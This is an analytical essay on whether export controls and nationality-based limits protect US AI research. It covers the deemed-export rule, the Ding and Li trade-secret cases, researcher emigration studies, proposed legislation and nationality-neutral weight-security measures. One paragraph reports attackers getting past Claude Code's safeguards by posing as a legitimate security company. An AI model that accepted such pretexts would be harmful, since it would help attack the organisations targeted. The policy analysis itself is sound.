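In its advertisements for the two grading jobs, the company can say that the work involves export-controlled technology and that the company may need government authorisation before giving some employees access. It does not list acceptable citizenships. If a candidate asks, the recruiter explains that green-card holders, refugees and people with asylum need no authorisation. The company then chooses the two best candidates. Both turn out to be Chinese citizens, one with a green card and one who will need an H-1B.

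The human resources department handles Form I-9 and accepts any valid documents the new employees choose. The export specialist contacts the two graders separately and tells them the company is checking whether it needs a licence to show them certain files. The first grader shows a green card, so the specialist ends the check without asking for a Chinese passport. For the second grader, the specialist has to establish the most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. The company needs this answer early because it has to complete the export certification on the visa petition. The specialist keeps these records apart from the I-9 files and writes nothing about export control on the I-9 forms.

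The first grader can open the folder on the first day. The company can apply for a licence for the second grader and, while it waits, assign that grader answers about unlisted organisms or questions whose answers are already in published papers. If BIS refuses the licence, or the company decides the wait is too long, it can permanently assign all answers about listed pathogens to the first grader.

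The company restricts the folder to named people, logs each time someone opens a file, and blocks its internal search tools and AI assistants from accessing the folder. The graders discuss the protocols in a room the rest of the team does not use. A visiting professor can attend the general project meeting but not the grading session.

The company has to repeat parts of this process when something changes. If the second of the graders gets a green card, the restriction should end as soon as the specialist has seen proof, so the company needs to tell affected employees that they can report a change of status. If one of the other seven moves into grading, that person goes through the export check for the first time. New material needs a new classification, even if it is added to a folder the company has already reviewed.

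The one real disadvantage of this procedure is that it leaves the company badly prepared for an order that restricts a whole model, as happened to Anthropic in June 2026, because the company by design knows the immigration status of very few employees. The company could then lawfully ask everyone who uses the model for their status, since their jobs would involve a controlled item, but it might have only 90 minutes to do so. It could prepare the questions and a secure place to store the answers in advance, and shut off the model for the whole team while it waits for replies. Collecting everyone's status beforehand would make the response faster, but it would go against the department's advice to prepare for an event that has happened once.

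## Whether limits based on nationality would protect AI research

The rules described so far let a company show employees who are Chinese citizens almost all of its safety team's unpublished work. Some officials and researchers reasonably worry that this leaves American AI research badly exposed. But the known thefts are weak evidence for limits based on nationality, because the deemed-export rule would probably not have stopped any of them.

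### The case for tighter limits

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known argument about the value of unpublished methods in the essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024). He wrote that better methods let a company train an equally good model with less computing power, so stolen methods could help a Chinese developer as much as a computing cluster ten or more times larger. If that is roughly right, it is odd that a company needs a licence to ship advanced chips to Shanghai but not to explain its training recipe to a Chinese citizen in California. Aschenbrenner called for strict vetting and security clearances, not a ban by nationality, but researchers on H-1B visas could not normally get a clearance, so the effect on them would be much the same.

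A second argument concerns pressure from the Chinese state. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires citizens to support state intelligence work. In a July 2020 speech, then-FBI Director Christopher Wray described Chinese agents threatening the relatives of people abroad whom Beijing wanted to return to China. He also said the threat came from the Chinese government and the Communist Party, not from Chinese people in general.

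Rewards may matter more than threats. The U.S. Department of Justice says government-sponsored "talent programs" in China offer incentives to researchers abroad who pass on what they know. Such an offer could tempt a researcher who has no sympathy for the Chinese government.

Some politicians have proposed limits based directly on nationality. In 2025 Senator Tom Cotton introduced a bill to keep Chinese citizens, among others, out of the Department of Energy's national laboratories unless the government granted a waiver. The Commerce Department's inspector general has also warned that exempting deemed exports from the chip controls could help China's military.

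The argument about families is the most serious of these, but the deemed-export rule is poorly designed for it. Chinese authorities can threaten the parents of a green-card holder or a naturalised American as easily as those of someone on an H-1B. Of the three, the rule covers only the H-1B holder, and it does so even if that person's whole family lives in California.

### Linwei Ding and Google

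The most prominent prosecution for stealing American AI secrets concerns Linwei Ding, a Chinese citizen who joined Google as a software engineer in 2019. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty Of Economic Espionage*, Ding took more than 2,000 pages of trade secrets between about May 2022 and April 2023. The pages described Google's AI chips, a custom network card, and the software that joins thousands of chips into a supercomputer for training large models, and contained no safety research.

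While still at Google, Ding discussed becoming chief technology officer of one Chinese start-up and then founded another. He told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology. He also applied to a talent programme in Shanghai.

In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding, a former Google engineer, of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, treated the verdict as proof of theft for the Chinese state in *Justice Department Marks First Successful Prosecution of Chinese AI-Related Economic Espionage* (2026). But Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reports that on 20 August Judge Vince Chhabria threw out all seven espionage convictions, though not the theft convictions, because prosecutors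 had not proved that Ding knew or intended that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government.

Chhabria found no sign that Ding's colleagues in China were affiliated with the government. The evidence suggested only that by late 2023 Ding wanted "to make money off the Chinese government", as quoted in MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026). The ruling described the theft as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*.

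Ding's lawyers asked for three months of home confinement, arguing that Google had suffered no actual loss (MLex, *Ex-Google engineer seeks home confinement in trade secrets case*, 2026). On 1 September, Chhabria sentenced him to a day less than a year in prison, two years of supervised release, nearly $190,000 in restitution and a $2,500 fine (Miller, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, 2026). Ding is appealing. In October, the State Department imposed sanctions on his business network (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*). The sanctions covered five entities (Hess, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*, 2026).

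#### Would a licence have stopped him?

Ding was in the final stages of getting a green card in 2020 and held one by the time of the trial, according to The Wire China. The exact date he received it is unclear. If he had it by May 2022, the deemed-export rule did not apply to him during any of the thefts.

If Ding got his green card later, it is still doubtful that Google needed a licence. Because of the exemption for advanced-chip technology, Google would have needed one only for material controlled on some other ground. It would then have been asking BIS to let Ding do the job he was hired for, and an approval would have authorised the access he abused. To keep the files from him by refusing, BIS would have had to guess in advance that he was more dangerous than the many other engineers with similar careers.

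If Ding had taken controlled technology to China, that would have been an actual export regardless of his immigration status. But all 14 charges were for espionage or theft, not export violations, and prosecutors offered no evidence that he had sent the secrets to anyone.

Google had better clues about Ding than his nationality. Its security staff questioned him in early December 2023, accepted his signed statement that he had deleted any confidential files, and closed the case. Later that month, an outsider told the company about a start-up pitch Ding had given in Beijing. Nicholas Eftimiades, a former Defense Intelligence Agency official who tracks Chinese espionage cases, called this "a big failure on the part of Google security". Better checks on undisclosed outside work might have exposed Ding sooner, and Google could have applied them to every engineer.

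### Xuechen Li and xAI

Xuechen Li was one of the first 20 or so engineers at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, and helped develop and train its Grok models. xAI's *Complaint* (2025) accuses Li of taking confidential information and trade secrets in July 2025, days before he resigned to join OpenAI. It says Li admitted this in writing and in meetings, with a lawyer present. Bloomberg Law's *Accused X.AI Code Thief Faces Civil Order, Criminal Probe* (2025) says he is accused of stealing xAI's "entire code base". Li's lawyer accepted that the court would issue a temporary restraining order, but worried that parts of it could force Li to give evidence against himself in a possible criminal case.

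Li holds a Chinese passport, but xAI says he also "purports to be a permanent resident of Canada". If that is true, and he became a Canadian resident after he became a Chinese citizen, anything xAI showed him in California counted as an export to Canada, and a licence requirement for China would not have applied. Grok's source code and training methods are probably EAR99, so xAI would not have needed a licence even if Li had never lived in Canada.

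Li's new employer was also American, and a rule designed to keep secrets from reaching China has little to do with an engineer moving between San Francisco Bay Area companies.

xAI sued OpenAI separately in September 2025. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the first version of that suit in February 2026 and the amended version in June, this time permanently. Lin said that xAI had not shown that OpenAI induced Li to reveal secrets, or that its engineers knew he might have done so, according to Reuters' *US judge dismisses Musk's xAI trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). The judge described OpenAI's questions about Li's past projects as routine hiring, and warned that the opposite ruling could expose any employer that asks candidates about earlier work, as Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* reports. The ruling did not decide whether Li took anything.

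### Other thefts and the question of prediction

Anthony Levandowski, a French-American engineer, took files about Google's self-driving cars before leaving for a venture that Uber soon bought. A judge sentenced him to 18 months in prison in 2020, longer than Ding's sentence, and President Trump pardoned him in January 2021. As a US citizen, he would not have needed a licence to see the files.

A biomedical case shows the same limit on the deemed-export rule. A married couple from China worked at a children's research institution and stole its trade secrets about isolating exosomes, which are tiny particles that cells release. Chemistry World's *Biomedical researchers lose US citizenship over trade secrets theft* reports that they had become American citizens and have now lost their citizenship. The rule would not have covered them if they were already citizens or permanent residents when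 they took the material.

These cases are too few and too varied to give a rate of theft by nationality. Andrew Kim's *Prosecuting Chinese 'Spies'* (2018) covers a larger sample of 136 cases under the Economic Espionage Act between 1997 and 2015, with 187 defendants. From 2009 onwards, about half of the defendants had Chinese names. But 21% of the defendants with Chinese names were never found guilty of spying or another serious crime, compared with 11% of those with Western names. This suggests that investigators were quicker to bring weak cases against people who seemed Chinese. The number of charges would then overstate any difference in behaviour, though a difference could still exist.

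Almost no Chinese researchers steal anything, as critics of nationality limits often point out, but such limits could still prevent most thefts. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a company has 300 researchers who are Chinese citizens and 700 who are not, and that each Chinese citizen has a one in 1,000 chance of stealing secrets in a given year, ten times the chance for everyone else. The company should then expect 0.3 thefts a year by Chinese citizens and 0.07 by the others. Excluding all 300 from its secrets would prevent about 81% of the expected thefts, but it would also shut out 999 honest people for every thief.

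If half of the 300 have green cards, limits under the deemed-export rule would prevent only about 41% of the expected thefts, because the rule doesn't apply to green-card holders. These figures are invented, and a smaller difference between the groups would weaken the case for the limits. The calculation is still useful because it shows that the disagreement is about whether nationality predicts theft well enough to justify the burden of the limits. A weak predictor can justify a minor precaution, such as a short conversation about outside employment, but not one that removes a large part of a company's research staff.

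The value of such limits also depends on whether staff are the main route by which capabilities reach China. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a group it believed to be backed by the Chinese state had used Claude Code, its programming tool, to attack about 30 organisations. Michael Aaron Cody recounts the episode in *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (2026). The attackers got past the safeguards by posing as a legitimate security company and did not need an employee's help.

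### What happens when researchers leave

Chinese-born researchers make up so much of the American AI workforce that a broad restriction would remove people companies cannot easily replace, and could send them to Chinese competitors. Opponents of such restrictions often cite Qian Xuesen, an aerospace engineer educated in the United States. The American government revoked his security clearance in 1950 over alleged communist ties and held him under partial house arrest before letting him leave in 1955. Qian went on to lead the development of China's missiles and helped launch its first satellite.

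His case is a poor basis for estimating how many people would leave today, because he was one extraordinary engineer. The China Initiative, which the Justice Department ran from November 2018 to February 2022, is more informative. It was meant to prosecute economic espionage and related crimes, but it also led to a series of cases against academics of Chinese origin, most of which failed.

For *Caught in the Crossfire* (2023), Yu Xie and colleagues surveyed 1,304 faculty members of Chinese descent at American universities between December 2021 and March 2022. Of these, 72% did not feel safe as academic researchers and 61% had thought about leaving the country. People who felt strongly about the subject may have been more likely to answer, so these percentages could be too high for Chinese-origin faculty as a whole. Having thought about leaving also doesn't mean that someone will leave.

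The same researchers used the affiliations on published papers to identify 19,955 scientists of Chinese descent who had begun their careers in the United States and left between 2010 and 2021. Annual departures rose from about 900 to 2,621 over that period, increasing faster after 2018. By 2021, about two-thirds of those leaving went to mainland China or Hong Kong.

The study is good evidence that departures accelerated, and weaker evidence of how many the China Initiative caused. The timing fits the theory that the initiative drove people away, but the pandemic began in 2020, and Chinese universities were offering better funding and salaries throughout the period. The number of Chinese scientists in the United States had also grown, so part of the increase would have occurred even if each scientist had been no more likely to leave.

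AI researchers seem to have been more likely to stay. In Sheehan and Zhuang's follow-up of 100 researchers, at most 13% left over six years that included most of the China Initiative. High pay and access to large computing clusters probably helped keep them. But the sample is small, and it misses students who decided not to come because it includes only people who were already working in the United States.

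Neither study tested a rule that would bar Chinese citizens from the models they are hired to work on. The China Initiative created fear, but most researchers kept their jobs and could continue their projects. A rule that kept H-1B holders from contributing to their own team's work would give them a stronger reason to leave, so the low departure rate among AI researchers may underestimate how many would go.

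Researchers who leave also take knowledge that file controls cannot remove. In a message to a Chinese business partner, Ding treated Google's documents as confidential but not what an employee knows after leaving. He was wrong about what this entitled him to do, and much of what an employee remembers can also be a trade secret. But a safety researcher who moves to Beijing can lawfully use general skill and experience, including a sense of which approaches are likely to fail. Driving such people out is therefore a poor way to keep China from learning how American laboratories work.

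### Which safety findings are dangerous to share

The cases so far mostly concern chips, software and training methods, which help a company build more capable models. Safety research has a different purpose, and some of it may be worth sharing with a rival. A Chinese company that learns to stop its model from deceiving operators becomes a stronger competitor, but its model also becomes less likely to cause an accident that affects other countries.

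Research that makes models safer is hard to share without also sharing ways to make them more useful. In 2022 OpenAI researchers described a method for training language models on human feedback, a standard alignment technique. The method made models more truthful and less toxic, but it also made them more useful. People preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters.

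Safety is also difficult to measure separately from general capabilities. In *Safetywashing*, Richard Ren and colleagues (2024) compared models' scores on safety tests with their general capabilities and found that many of the safety scores rose largely because the models had become more capable. A company that publishes a way to improve one of those scores may mostly be helping others build more capable models.

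In *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025), Ben Bucknall and colleagues assessed whether cooperation in each area would advance dangerous capabilities, expose sensitive information or give a rival a chance to do harm. They judged two areas most suitable for cooperation, methods for verifying what another party is doing with its AI systems and shared protocols for safety work. Verification works only if both sides understand and trust the methods, so keeping them secret would defeat the purpose. A company would therefore gain very little security by keeping its Chinese staff away from them.

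For the material in the opening example, the case for sharing depends on what a reader could do with it:

| Finding | Who benefits from sharing it | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Method for verifying how others use AI | Governments and companies that want to enforce an agreement | A rival learns where the checks are weak |
| Interpretability or alignment method | Any developer, including a Chinese one | The method also makes a rival's model more useful |
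| Newly discovered software flaw | The people who can fix it | Attackers use it before the repair |
| Prompt that defeats a model's safeguards | The developer and trusted testers | Anyone can use it to misuse the model |
| Production step for a listed pathogen | Almost nobody outside the evaluation | A reader could cause mass harm |

The handling of software flaws is a good example of controlled sharing. Cody notes that Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for finding and repairing flaws in open-source software, had identified more than 10,000 high-severity and critical vulnerabilities before the June order. Maintainers need such findings to protect the software's users, but publishing them immediately would help attackers.

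Cody argues that there is no real difference between offensive and defensive uses of an AI model, because reading code to fix a flaw also shows how to exploit it. Finding the flaw does serve both purposes, but a team can then describe it well enough for someone to repair it without supplying a finished attack. Companies rely on this distinction every day, although it is imperfect.

Nationality helps little in sorting these findings. An American who leaks a pathogen protocol does as much damage as a Chinese citizen who leaks it, and a Chinese researcher repairing a flaw needs to know about it. Nationality matters more for alignment methods, because the fear there is specifically that a Chinese company will benefit. But the case for sharing is also strongest for these methods, since they may make that company's models safer.

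### What the main proposals would change

The proposals below would affect two researchers on the same safety team very differently if both were Chinese citizens but one had an H-1B visa and the other a green card.

#### The ENFORCE Act

Representative Michael McCaul and colleagues from both parties introduced the ENFORCE Act in May 2024 to make it easier for the Commerce Department to control exports of AI systems. The bill would also have let the department restrict what Americans do, including working with foreigners to develop AI systems that threaten national security. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it the same month, but it did not become law before that Congress ended in January 2025.

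The bill alone would not have removed either researcher from the team, because BIS would first have had to write a rule. That rule could have reached further than the deemed-export rule, which applies here only if a colleague releases technology to the H-1B holder. It could have restricted the collaboration itself, even if the H-1B holder contributed ideas and learned nothing controlled. The green-card holder, who generally counts as a US person under the EAR, might then have needed permission to work with the H-1B holder.

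#### The Remote Access Security Act

The Remote Access Security Act would give BIS clear authority over foreigners who use controlled items through a network. The House passed the bill in January 2026, but it will lapse unless the Senate also passes it before the current Congress ends in early January 2027.

Supporters are mainly thinking of Chinese companies that rent advanced chips in other countries' data centres. The effect on the H-1B holder would depend on whether BIS applied the new power to models as well as chips, and to people inside the United States as well as abroad. If it did both, the government would no longer have to argue that sending a prompt to a hosted model "releases" technology. That would close the largest legal gap in the June order, but the act would not put any model on the control list.

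#### A temporary 0Y521 listing

BIS can create a temporary control without waiting for Congress, and it has done so for AI software. In January 2020 it used the 0Y521 series to control certain programs that train neural networks to recognise objects in satellite and aerial images. The listing required a licence for exports to every country except Canada.

If BIS listed the weights of some frontier models in the same way, the H-1B holder would probably need a licence to work with them directly, but the green-card holder and a Canadian colleague on a work visa would not. BIS could exempt permanent staff, as it did in ECCN 4E091. Without an exemption, the listing would restrict interpretability researchers more than colleagues who only test a model's answers.

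Khawam argues that export controls on AI can still work if the government applies them at the right chokepoints. Cody accepts this for chipmaking machines, which are heavy and come from very few producers, but rejects it for models, which are files that someone can send in seconds. Weights that a company keeps on its own servers are a partial exception, because only a few people can reach them and controlling their access is feasible. But a company can control that access without a licensing rule.

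#### Export controls as leverage

Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, said in October 2026 that export controls can keep AI companies in line. Stan reports that he cited earlier limits on exporting encryption and on foreign nationals' use of a technology as precedents. Michael also said that Anthropic came under export controls within two hours of refusing to withdraw a model that the government knew someone had jailbroken. He is a vice chair of the Super Intelligence Force, a new White House task force on AI, and is responsible for the government's relationship with the companies.

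The threat evidently gets a company to respond to a security flaw. But it makes the H-1B holder's access depend on a dispute between their employer and the government that they have no part in. A company might agree to the government's terms partly to get its foreign researchers back to work, which gives officials a reason to include those researchers in the limits even when they are not the risk. The green-card holder would be unaffected unless, as in June, the company shut the model down for everyone.

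#### Security rules that ignore nationality

*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Sella Nevo and colleagues at the research organisation RAND, recommends that companies keep fewer copies of the weights, give fewer people access to them, and run programmes to detect employees who misuse their access. These measures apply to everyone, whatever their nationality, so a researcher would get access if their work required it and lose it when the project ended.

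Such rules would have applied to Ding regardless of when he got his green card, to Li despite his Canadian residency, and to Levandowski, so they fit the known cases better than nationality limits do. However, researchers dislike constant monitoring and work more slowly when they have to request each dataset. A company that makes the rules too strict could lose staff of every nationality.

Access logs cannot fully address the worry about coercion. A researcher whose parents are being threatened in China may need the sensitive files for work, so nothing in the log would look unusual. The company could require two people to approve any transfer of the most sensitive material, and give employees a confidential way to report pressure without automatically losing their jobs. Employees who expect to be treated as suspects because of their nationality are less likely to report it.
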